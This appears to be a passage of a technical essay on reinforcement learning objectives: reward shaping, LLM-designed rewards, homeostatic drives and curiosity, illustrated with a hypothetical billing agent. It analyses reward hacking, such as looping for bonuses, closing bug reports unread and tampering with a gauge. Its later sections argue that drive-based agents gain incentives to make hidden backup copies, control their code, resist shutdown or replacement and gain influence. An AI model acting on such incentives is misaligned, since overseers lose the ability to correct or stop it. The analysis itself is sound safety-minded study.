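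The drawback of strict priorities is that the lower objectives rarely matter. They only break ties, and because learned values are noisy, ties are uncommon unless the designer counts small differences as ties. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that should never be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice. For the billing agent, "never delete customer records" might qualify, but "close bugs quickly" wouldn't.

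**Limits on expected values** are more flexible but have stranger effects. Suppose the company allows a 5% chance of a wrong invoice and a quick patch carries a 10% chance, so shipping the patch breaks the limit. Flipping a coin between the patch and a proper repair meets the limit exactly and is faster on average than always repairing. The agent therefore ranks the repair above the patch but the coin flip above the repair, which violates independence. If the coin lands on the patch and the agent checks the limit again, it will refuse to ship the patch. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that even when the goal and the limits use several discount factors, the best policy needs only a little randomisation, for a limited time.

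A limit can also bring the procrastination back. Requiring that work stay worth at least 2.70 allows exactly one day of play, but an agent that applies the same limit afresh each day can play for another day every time and put off work forever. To prevent this, the agent has to keep track of how much of its allowance it has used, so it again needs a stored number that depends on the past.

A simple penalty for risk avoids these oddities because it is just another term in a weighted sum. But in one of Shakerinava and colleagues' examples, an agent with a penalty cuts through a dangerous area to shorten its route, while one that puts safety first goes around it. And if the penalty has its own discount factor, Pitis's theorem applies to it.

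**Thresholds on totals** also require choosing which total to use. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, consider three workers who share three jobs involving toxic substances. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. On the most toxic job, the most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 a day, which is fairly safe, but that comes to 525 over 30 days. The next most skilled would absorb 28 a day, so rotating the job lowers the first worker's monthly dose but takes the second above 25 in a day. They found that planning by the day, by the month and by the long-run average gave three different schedules, and planning for all three at once gave a fourth.

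They argue that no existing method handles all of these timescales together. The billing agent could easily need such a method if its owner wants no badly wrong invoices, few errors in any month and a low error rate over the whole contract. The standard model for several objectives also applies one γ to all of them, so an agent whose objectives discount at different rates would have the procrastination problem too.

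## Reward shaping for distant goals

Giving a distant reward full weight doesn't help an agent that never reaches it. In DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents there for 3,000 attempts with a reward only for reaching the goal, and the agents succeeded in 2.3% of the last 100. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, explain that such tasks are hard because every failed attempt has the same return. Until the agent succeeds by luck, it can't tell a near miss from aimless wandering. After a success, it still has to work out which steps mattered.

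The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward for signs of progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It earned a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

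### Rewarding changes in potential

Klassen's slides explain a paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), which identified the shaping rewards that avoid this problem. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), which is a score for how promising the state looks. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding the potential-based bonus F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if the potential is a poor guide to the goal. They also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, adding any other bonus for moving between states can change the optimal policy in some environment. Milestone rewards for web agents and an overseer's approval therefore have no such guarantee unless they are potential-based.

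To prove the first part, follow a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, so they cancel. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). On an endless path, the first term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. On a path that ends, the designer removes it by giving the final state a potential of zero. The remaining −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

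Suppose the billing agent has to fix two failing tests. When both pass, the attempt ends and the agent receives a reward of 10. Each fix takes one step, γ is 0.9, and the agent can also break a test it has fixed. A plain progress bonus adds 3 whenever a test starts to pass and subtracts nothing when one breaks. The potential-based version gives the state with one passing test a potential of 3 and the other two states a potential of 0. The agent then receives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the first fix, −3 for breaking that test, and 10 − 3 = 7 for the second fix.

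| Plan | No shaping | Plain bonus | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix both tests | 9 | 14.7 | 9 |
| Fix and break one test forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the agent gets more reward from the loop than from finishing the job. With the potential-based reward, breaking the test subtracts 3 one step later, which discounts to 2.7 and cancels the gain from the fix. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around the loop can still earn shaping reward, as the fix does here, but no policy can raise its return by looping. This corrects the description people sometimes give, that a loop earns no shaping reward.

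The agent now gets a useful signal the first time it fixes a test, before it has ever finished the job. The ideal potential would be the optimal value function V. The total reward for a step would then be r + γV(s′) − V(s), which averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one, so an agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A good potential shortens the optimization horizon an agent needs without changing its objective.

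The optimal value function is unknown at the start, but a rough estimate of it can help. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's grid worlds, each move gave a reward of -1 and went in a random direction a fifth of the time. They estimated the number of moves needed to reach the goal as the distance divided by 0.8 and used the negative of that number as the potential. Potentials like this substantially reduced learning time.

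### Conditions that are easy to break

Shaping can make an agent prefer a worse outcome if the potential is not zero at the end of an attempt. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first state and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero fixes this. The potential should be zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a step limit, but the same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it.

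Language models usually use a γ of 1, so any potential left at the end counts in full. The per-turn rewards that Ma and colleagues used on AppWorld add up to the increase in the fraction of tests passed from the start of an attempt to its end. A failed attempt that passes two thirds of the tests therefore scores higher than one that passes none. Partial success may well be worth rewarding, but rewarding it changes the objective, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

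An attempt that is cut short needs different treatment if the learner adds its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed. When the learner has been trained on shaped rewards, that estimate already has the last state's potential subtracted from it. The designer should then leave that potential in the shaping reward, where it cancels the subtraction.

The shaping reward also has to use the same γ as the return. A designer might reward the plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent discounts at 0.9. If the shaping reward uses a factor γ_F and the return uses γ, the sum contains an extra

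(γ_F − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

When γ_F is larger, the agent earns reward just for spending time in states with a high potential. Suppose the state with one passing test has a potential of 12 instead. With the plain change, fixing one test and then doing nothing earns 12, while fixing both earns 12 + 0.9 × (10 − 12) = 10.2, so the agent should stop halfway. The correct formula gives 10.8 for the first fix and then subtracts 1.2 for each step of waiting. These penalties have a discounted total of 10.8, so stopping halfway earns nothing overall.

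An agent that learns values at several horizons breaks this condition automatically if its learners share one shaping reward. Go back to a potential of 3 and a shaping reward built with 0.9. For a learner with γ = 0.5, fixing one test and stopping should be worth 0, but the shared shaping reward makes it worth 2.4. Each learner i needs its own term:

Fᵢ = γᵢΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping then lowers all of a learner's action values in state s by Φ(s), so an agent that acts on a weighted sum of the learners' values still makes the same choice. The learners can use different potentials, which makes sense because the ideal potential depends on γ. For example, finishing both fixes is worth 9 at γ = 0.9 but only 5 at γ = 0.5. Comparing values across horizons, such as to infer a reward's timing from the ratio of two values, requires adding the potentials back first. The same applies to an agent whose objectives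 have different discount factors.

### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as adding Φ(s) to its initial Q-values and leaving the rewards unchanged. Both agents make the same updates from the same experience, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the TD error through either the reward or the initial values. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on the differences between action values in a state. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as an initial estimate that experience gradually corrects.

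Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because each action that turns out worse than expected loses value and the agent tries others. Adding a constant to every potential except the final one, which stays at zero, can therefore change the speed of learning without changing the optimal policy.

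This equivalence applies to agents that learn values. Exact potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO in its usual form, because at γ = 1 every attempt's shaping rewards add up to the same constant, which GRPO removes when it compares attempts. Shaping can help only if the method assigns credit turn by turn. *PGPO* (2026) does this for language-model agents by estimating each state's potential from groups of attempts and turning one-step differences in potential into credit. *TACO* (2026), a method for training tool use, applies potential differences to whole attempts after GRPO's normalisation, and describes the theorem as an argument that the design is sound, not as a guarantee for the full system.

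### Rewards that language models write

Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a task description and write a Python function to calculate extra rewards. Agents then trained with these rewards. In a second version, agents first trained for 500 attempts, and the model revised its function after seeing their scores and warnings about likely faults, for up to three rounds. The functions didn't have to be potential-based. Each figure below is an average success rate over ten training runs.

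| Task | No shaping | First draft | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped greatly on the first two tasks, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, but hurt performance on the other two. One draft of the shaping reward for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, as in the bicycle problem, and succeeded about 5% of the time. The quality of the draft mattered far more than chance variation in training. On DoorKey, the standard deviation of success rates was 47.5 percentage points across drafts and 0.3 across repeated training on one draft.

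It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement. When the model saw only its scores and a request to do better, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common mistakes raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%, without any diagnosis of the particular draft. Wang and colleagues then used the same full instructions for the first draft and the revisions, testing three language models on the two tasks. None of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revising. Writing and testing several drafts did about as well as revising for the same number of model calls. A designer could probably get most of the benefit by listing the known mistakes at the start and trying out a few drafts.

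Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, try to keep the theorem's guarantee. They use a language model to break a task into subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is that score times a constant, so wrong scores should slow learning without changing the optimal policy. In a test on a problem with three states, the optimal policy was the same under four different potentials, including one up to 20 times the size of the true reward.

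The guarantee fails when the subgoal changes, because the formula scores both the old and new states against the old subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, the new state gets a score near 1, but the following step subtracts that state's score for the next subgoal, which may be near 0. The terms no longer cancel, so the agent in effect earns a bonus of about c for each subgoal it completes. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the guarantee. The three-state check had no subgoals, so it couldn't reveal the problem.

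Hounwanou and colleagues didn't test whether their shaping speeds up learning. It needs about two model calls per step, which was too slow on their computers, so they switched it off in the training trial. They did test the model's plans on 20 grid-world tasks. On average, the plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written plans and included about five others. In the training trial, the program that checks for completed subgoals never recognised the model's wording, so no agent got past its first subgoal.

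Müller and Kudenko trained agents with a potential learned from a small vision-language model's judgements. The model picks which of two images is closer to the goal, and a neural network learns the potential from these choices. The potential is zero at the end of an attempt and at most 0.9 before then. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the step that reaches it always gives a total reward of at least 0.1, which keeps finishing attractive to an agent that is still learning. The method sped up learning on simulated robot tasks, even though a small model's judgements are less accurate than a large one's.

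Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, apply the theorem to an agent's harness, the program around a language model that decides whether it should next search, call a tool, check a draft or submit an answer. Attempts have at most H steps and there is no discounting, so the shaping reward is

Φₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), with Φ_H = 0

The potential can depend on the step number t, so the same draft could count for less near the deadline. Yi and Song also prove that a bonus for taking a particular action can change the optimal policy. If a correct answer earns 1 and every check earns 0.1, the best policy keeps checking until it has just enough time left to submit.

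In their experiments, they set every potential to zero and trained a controller only on the final scores of recorded attempts. The controller scored 18.2 percentage points higher than the original harnesses on customer-service tasks, 13.2 higher on database tasks and 10.0 higher on coding. These gains are evidence that final scores can be enough to train a controller with only seven kinds of step to choose from, but they provide no evidence about shaping, since the experiments didn't use it.

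### What an agent learns along the way

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it can greatly change how an agent behaves while it is still learning. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes this distinction, and *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows how much it can matter. In the 2026 experiments, agents crossed a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal, seeing only a small area around themselves. In one task, they had to pass through the only gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt. The experiments compared potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal, potentials based on the shortest walkable path, and a plain progress bonus.

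None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned the task. In the lava task, the shortest-path potential made learning faster than no shaping, while the straight-line potential gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. The extra deaths happened because the potential rose from −1 at the start position to 0 at the goal, but also had to be 0 in the lava, which ends the attempt. An agent halfway across therefore got a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole attempt, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the optimal policy still avoids the lava, but an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet.

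Adding 1 to the potentials of all states except the final ones would penalize stepping into the lava, but it would also weaken the signal for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift on a grid with a wall instead of lava, where some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. The shift didn't help, and the cause is still unknown.

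The theorem also doesn't determine what the agent will be motivated by. Early in training, the billing agent may be rewarded only for getting a first test to pass, so it could come to pursue passing tests for its own sake. As with unshaped rewards, later training corrects this aim only if the aim leads to behaviour that earns less reward, so the company may deploy an agent that still pursues the milestones.

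Wiewiora's result suggests one way this could happen. An agent that stores a separate value for every state keeps the designer's initial estimate for any state it never visited in training, so its decisions about entering those states follow the potential. The effect is harder to predict in neural networks because they generalise between states. The most direct test would be to give trained agents cases where a milestone and the goal conflict, but none of these experiments did so.

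Shaping also preserves any faults in the reward function. If training runs end before the invoices go out, the reward omits any loss from those invoices, and a correctly built shaping reward can't make up for the omission. The designer has to measure the invoices or deliberately change the objective by rewarding an estimate of how they will turn out.

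## Built-in drives

A drive is a reward source built into the agent that depends on the agent's internal state, so food is much more rewarding before lunch than after. Unlike a shaping reward, which speeds up learning and is meant to leave the agent's goal unchanged, a drive is part of the goal. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Clark Hull, who held that a bodily deficit such as hunger creates a drive and that whatever reduces the drive is a reward. Engineers use the same scheme for robots that monitor their own fuel or temperature. A software agent has no body, but a designer can give it similar variables, such as the number of open bugs or the hours since the last backup.

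### Reward as a shrinking need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea into a reward function. Each regulated quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a present level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*. The drive is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points:

D = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

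The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The exponents n and m control how needs of different sizes compare. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because that matches several facts about animals. The table uses n = 4 and m = 2, so a single need of size d gives a drive of d².

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
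|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and less to one that is also very thirsty, so the animal in the third row should drink first. Once both needs are met, more food or water is a punishment. The formula also makes the animal cautious. With a food deficit of 3, a guaranteed 2 units is worth 9 − 1 = 8, while a coin flip between nothing and 4 units supplies the same amount of food on average but has an average worth of only 4.

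Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have a need. In one experiment, rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days of repeated injections, the drop faded. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this result by training an ordinary reinforcement learner on their drive-based reward. Its learned values let it predict that reward from the cue.

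Animals have to estimate the value of food and drink before digesting them. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth, but not for the same water delivered straight into the stomach, even though both quench thirst. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain calculates the reward from taste, as an estimate of what the food or drink will do. A wrong estimate can lead to the wrong behaviour. Saccharin attracts animals without feeding them, and if very tasty food carried a bonus of 2 per unit, an animal with the drive d² would keep eating until it was one unit past its set point. A billing agent with a drive to keep the number of bugs low has the same weakness if it takes that number from a bug tracker, because closing reports unread reduces the drive just as much as fixing the bugs.

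### Why this reward needs discounting

Without discounting (γ = 1), these rewards cancel as shaping rewards do, leaving only the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Suppose an animal starts with a drive of 9. It can go straight to the set point, or it can let the drive rise to 25, stay there for a step, and then return to the set point. The rewards are 9 on the direct route and −16, 0 and 25 on the other. Both add up to 9, so the animal has no reason to avoid spending time in serious need.

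At γ = 0.9 the second route is worth −16 + 0.81 × 25 = 4.25, and the direct one is still worth 9. In general, for a path that ends at the set point,

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the starting drive and the later terms are the drives after each step. Whenever γ is below 1, maximizing the return is therefore the same as minimizing the discounted total of need. The second term, in effect a payment for spending time in good states, would spoil a shaping reward, but here it is the whole point. A designer who "corrected" the formula by multiplying the later drive by γ would remove the agent's reason to look after itself.

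Keramati and Gutkin's conclusion that animals have to discount future rewards to stay healthy follows only if reward is the *change* in drive. An agent that instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would prefer the direct route even at γ = 1, by 50 points in this example. The per-step penalty is the safer choice for an artificial agent on a job of fixed length. When reward is the change in drive, the factor (1 − γ) shrinks the difference between the two routes as the agent becomes more far-sighted. At γ = 0.999 the difference is only about 0.05, which a learner could easily miss.

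### Motivation as an input

An agent acts on learned values, and the values it learned while hungry may be wrong once it is thirsty. Relearning them each time its needs change is slow. *Neural Networks With Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the agent's needs to its value function as an extra input, so that Q depends on the situation, the action and a list of motivation levels μ. The reward for an outcome is its physical amount multiplied by the matching μ. Rats normally dislike very salty food, which corresponds to μ = −1. After a low-salt diet, μ becomes +1, and the same food is attractive without any new learning about where it is.

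One experiment placed an agent in a grid of four rooms that offer food, water, sleep and play. Each motivation grows by 1 per step up to a ceiling and falls to zero when the agent visits the matching room. If the ceiling is high, staying in one room earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, alternating between two rooms earns 1, and touring all four earns 3.3. With a ceiling of 1, the tour earns only 0.67, so alternating is better. The researchers trained 41 networks with different ceilings. Networks that received the motivation levels as input found the best strategy for both high and low ceilings. When the researchers hid the levels but calculated rewards as before, only one network learned the tour, and 13 did worse than random wandering. Without the levels, a network can't detect that a room it left nine steps ago has become valuable.

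A single network that also received the ceiling as an input switched strategies without any change to its weights. This suggests training the billing agent on many different balances between speed and accuracy, then letting the owner set the balance each week. The agent would adjust at once, but it would be reliable only within the range it had trained on.

The four-room task has a flaw that a designer shouldn't copy. The agent loses no reward while a need goes unmet, and it earns more for meeting a need it has neglected. A billing agent that earned a reward equal to the age of each bug it fixed would have little reason to hurry. In Keramati and Gutkin's model the agent loses reward as a need grows, so it gains nothing by neglecting one. The motivation levels can also produce something like addiction. In an earlier version of the work, *Neural networks with motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and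 colleagues (2019) capped three needs at 1 and let a fourth, "smoking", grow to 10. The network learned to spend five steps in one room and then satisfy the smoking need.

The 2019 paper also compares the model with the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in motivated behaviour. Three mice heard tones that predicted drops of water in some blocks of trials and puffs of air in others. The 149 recorded neurons included two large groups, one more active for rewards and one for punishments. A network that received the tone and a motivation of +1 or −1 developed the same two groups. The network's units mostly excited others in their own group and inhibited those in the other group, which helped the network hold an expectation until the outcome arrived. This wiring is a prediction that experimenters can test in mice. The match in activity makes the model plausible, but many networks that have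 to tell good outcomes from bad might develop two such groups.

### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal

Singh and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be rewarded for exactly what its designer wants. They define the *optimal reward function* as the one that produces the best results by the designer's measure when a particular agent learns from it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. In nature, evolution takes the place of the designer, and the measure is reproductive success.

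In one experiment, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which stays invisible until the bird reaches it. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in another corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The researchers tried rewards that combined one part for eating with another for taking actions the bird hadn't recently taken in the same place.

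| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only (the designer's goal) | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Best mixture found | 408.7 |

The bird did far worse than chance when its reward was the designer's goal. It planned with a model that didn't record where it had just looked, so it kept expecting food where it had once found some and got stuck. The best mixture of rewards gave nearly seven times as much weight to trying something new as to eating, which made the bird search the corridors systematically.

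Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, directly tested the effect of limited foresight. Their bird could see the worm, which was up to eight steps away, but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. At intermediate planning depths, adding the reward for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more steps would have. When the bird planned eight or more steps ahead, the reward for eating alone was already optimal. A built-in drive can therefore compensate for an agent's limited foresight.

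A built-in drive can prepare an agent for rewards too distant to affect its own decisions. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, agents lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, and no food appeared in the first 10,000. The agents had a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so food that far away had practically no weight in their decisions. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and kept the one that led to the most food over a whole life, so their choice took the later food into account. This reward made opening boxes mildly attractive. Agents with it played with the boxes while they were empty and already knew the best route when food arrived.

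The drawback is that the agent now pursues a goal its designer doesn't have. Some of the 54,000 reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but left them too busy to eat. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but for the same reason it couldn't have helped the bird, whose optimal policy under the designer's goal was to get stuck. A drive chosen to make up for a weakness may also become harmful once the weakness is gone. Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each planning depth, so their results don't show how an agent behaves when it plans further ahead but keeps its old reward. A company that upgrades the model behind its billing agent would have to test whether the agent's drives had become harmful.

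Trying thousands of reward functions is feasible only for tiny agents. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) instead uses two nested learning loops. In the inner loop, a new agent learns over a "lifetime" of many attempts, using only the learned reward. The outer loop calculates how a small change in the reward function would have changed the agent's policy, and therefore the real task reward over the lifetime, then adjusts the function to increase that reward. Tracing this effect through thousands of updates is impractical, so the method traces it through a few and uses a learned value function to estimate the rest.

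The reward function is a neural network that receives the agent's full history, so it can reward visiting new places until the agent has found the goal. Zheng and colleagues report that the learned rewards still worked for different kinds of agent and when the effects of actions changed, whereas policies copied from earlier agents did not transfer well. They explain that a reward captures what to achieve, while a policy captures how. But a drive stored in a network's weights is as hard to inspect as the agent itself, whereas a designer can read a hand-written one.

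*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) presents a method that limits the damage a poor drive can do. The method trains a separate exploring policy for each of several built-in rewards, then uses what they find to train a main policy on the task reward alone. The drives affect where the agent explores, but the deployed policy has no direct incentive to satisfy them.

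### Curiosity and noise

Drives based on bodily needs do not explain a large part of animal behaviour. Singh and colleagues recount experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Curiosity appears too soon after birth for an animal to have learned it by associating exploration with food, so it is probably a drive of its own.

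In a common artificial version of curiosity, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and its prediction error is its reward. As its predictions about a place improve, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on.

The method fails when something is inherently unpredictable. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the agent watches. The agent eventually gets no reward for anything it can learn to predict, but it keeps getting rewarded for watching the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting agents change to a random channel. The agents were rewarded for reaching the end of the maze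 as well as for curiosity, and they learned far more slowly when the television was there. A curious billing agent would probably be drawn to flaky tests, which pass or fail at random.

One remedy is to reward the *fall* in prediction error. The random screen then yields no reward, because the error never falls, while a learnable pattern yields reward until the agent has learned it. In practice this is difficult because the agent has to estimate a small change in a noisy quantity.

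Sorg and colleagues instead averaged the errors with their signs before squaring, so that for the random screen the +0.5s and −0.5s cancel. The remaining error is high only where the agent's model is systematically wrong. In their test, two squares inside a dark room looked identical to the agent, so it could never model the room correctly. The best reward they found penalized places with a high remaining error, with a weight of −0.96, and added a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent took the longer route and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when rewarded only for eating. Curiosity about the room would have been useless because the agent couldn't learn to model it, and no measure of current error can distinguish what an agent hasn't learned yet from what it never will.

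Researchers still use prediction error as a built-in drive. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets one bonus for novelty within an attempt and another for prediction error. It also receives the combined bonus as an input, much as Shuvaev and colleagues' networks receive their needs.

Another candidate drive is *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a small grid. From the central square, four moves lead to four different squares, so the agent's choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about where it will be. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are only three outcomes and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The drive steers the agent towards places where it has more options.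 This is harmless in a grid, but a capable agent with the same drive would have a direct reason to gain access and influence.

### Needs that can be satisfied

Unlike empowerment and profit, a homeostatic need has a natural stopping point. An animal with a drive of 9 can't gain more than 9 from food, and overeating makes it worse off. Some safety researchers therefore propose giving agents several needs with set points instead of one quantity to maximize. A billing agent whose needs are fewer than five open bugs, a tested backup and a moderate server bill gains nothing from a thousandfold increase in its budget. Because a large deficit counts for much more than a small one, the agent also shouldn't sacrifice one need completely for another.

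*BioBlue* (Pihlakas et al., 2025) tested whether language models behave this way. The models read descriptions of simple simulated situations and had to keep one or more quantities near their targets over many steps. They often managed this at first, and in some runs until the end. In other runs they began to push a quantity up without limit or to attend to only one of several objectives, and they usually didn't recover. The models got their targets from a prompt and had no training on a homeostatic reward, so we can infer little from their failures about agents that have had such training. But the failures are good evidence that describing a bounded goal to a model isn't enough to get bounded behaviour over a long task.

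A more basic objection is that an agent whose needs are all met may still have unmet needs in the future, so it can always benefit from making its set point more secure. Suppose the billing agent receives a daily penalty equal to the square of its number of open bugs, and each day there is a 1% chance of an outage that adds ten bugs. The expected penalty from outages is 0.01 × 100 = 1 per day. A safeguard that halves the risk reduces this penalty by 0.5 per day, a second by 0.25, and a third by 0.125, so the benefit shrinks but never reaches zero. Spare servers are a safeguard, but so are hidden backup copies of the agent, control over who may edit the code, and resistance to being switched off.

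The steep penalty for large deficits makes this worse. If the penalty were equal to the number of bugs, the first safeguard would be worth only 0.05 per day. The steep penalty stops an agent from sacrificing one need for another, but it also gives the agent a stronger motive to insure itself against rare disasters. The rats that warmed themselves before the alcohol arrived were doing the same thing on a small scale.

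A penalty for each safeguard does provide a stopping point. At a penalty of 0.1 per day, the billing agent would add three and stop. But the designer has to set a penalty for every kind of safeguard, including ones that nobody has thought of, and an agent that finds a way to take control of its environment with little penalty would use it. The agent could also tamper with the gauge, which may be the lowest-penalty way to keep a reading at its set point. Satiable needs improve on an open-ended objective by removing the incentive to acquire ever more for its own sake, but they don't remove the incentive to acquire more for protection.

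### Drive-based agents in 2026

In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that needs such as hunger are too reactive to guide an agent for long. They build a household agent, ValuePlanner, around seven values, including achievement, pleasure and stewardship. A fixed set of weights defines its personality. One language model proposes subgoals, a critic looks for plans that would serve the values better, and a conventional planning program works out the individual actions.

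The ten test scenarios, set in a simulated home, paired each of five personalities with two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. A language model scored how much each agent's behaviour served its values.

| Agent | Value gained | Match with assigned values | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs-driven baseline | 11.9 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner without the critic | 12.4 | – | – |
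| ValuePlanner | 17.1 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

The match is a rank correlation between the assigned values and those the scoring model inferred from behaviour. The simplest baseline, which plans one step at a time, scored 0.81, so ValuePlanner didn't express its assigned personality more faithfully than the others. Nearly all of ValuePlanner's lead in value gained came from the critic. Since the baselines also received descriptions of the seven values, the experiment shows the benefit of revising plans but provides little evidence that values are better than needs. ValuePlanner's objective is also an open-ended total, limited only by the scoring model giving less credit for repeating similar actions.

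Belikov proposes combining several built-in rewards in a world where energy is too limited for an agent to repeat one rewarding behaviour forever. The article describes three experiments but reports no results from them.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) suggests pairing a language model, which would work out how to do things, with a separate adaptive drive that would decide what to continue, stop or change. The paper tests only the drive, in a simulated petri dish. A controller with 20 parameters steers a "bacterium", and its lifetime runs down 20 times more slowly near food. Controllers receive no reward, but when a lifetime runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over.

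In one version of the dish, this selection raised the share of time spent near food from 3% to between 68% and 86%. When Shkolnikov reversed the food sensor, the population adapted again. In another version, the controllers came to push constantly backward, whatever their sensors detected. This happened to hold the bacterium just inside the feeding area, though steering by the sensors would have worked better. Selection of this kind favours any behaviour that keeps a controller running, whether or not the designer intended it. If a company trained the billing agent's drive in the same way, the training would favour resisting replacement.

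## How conditioning turns rewards into learned goals

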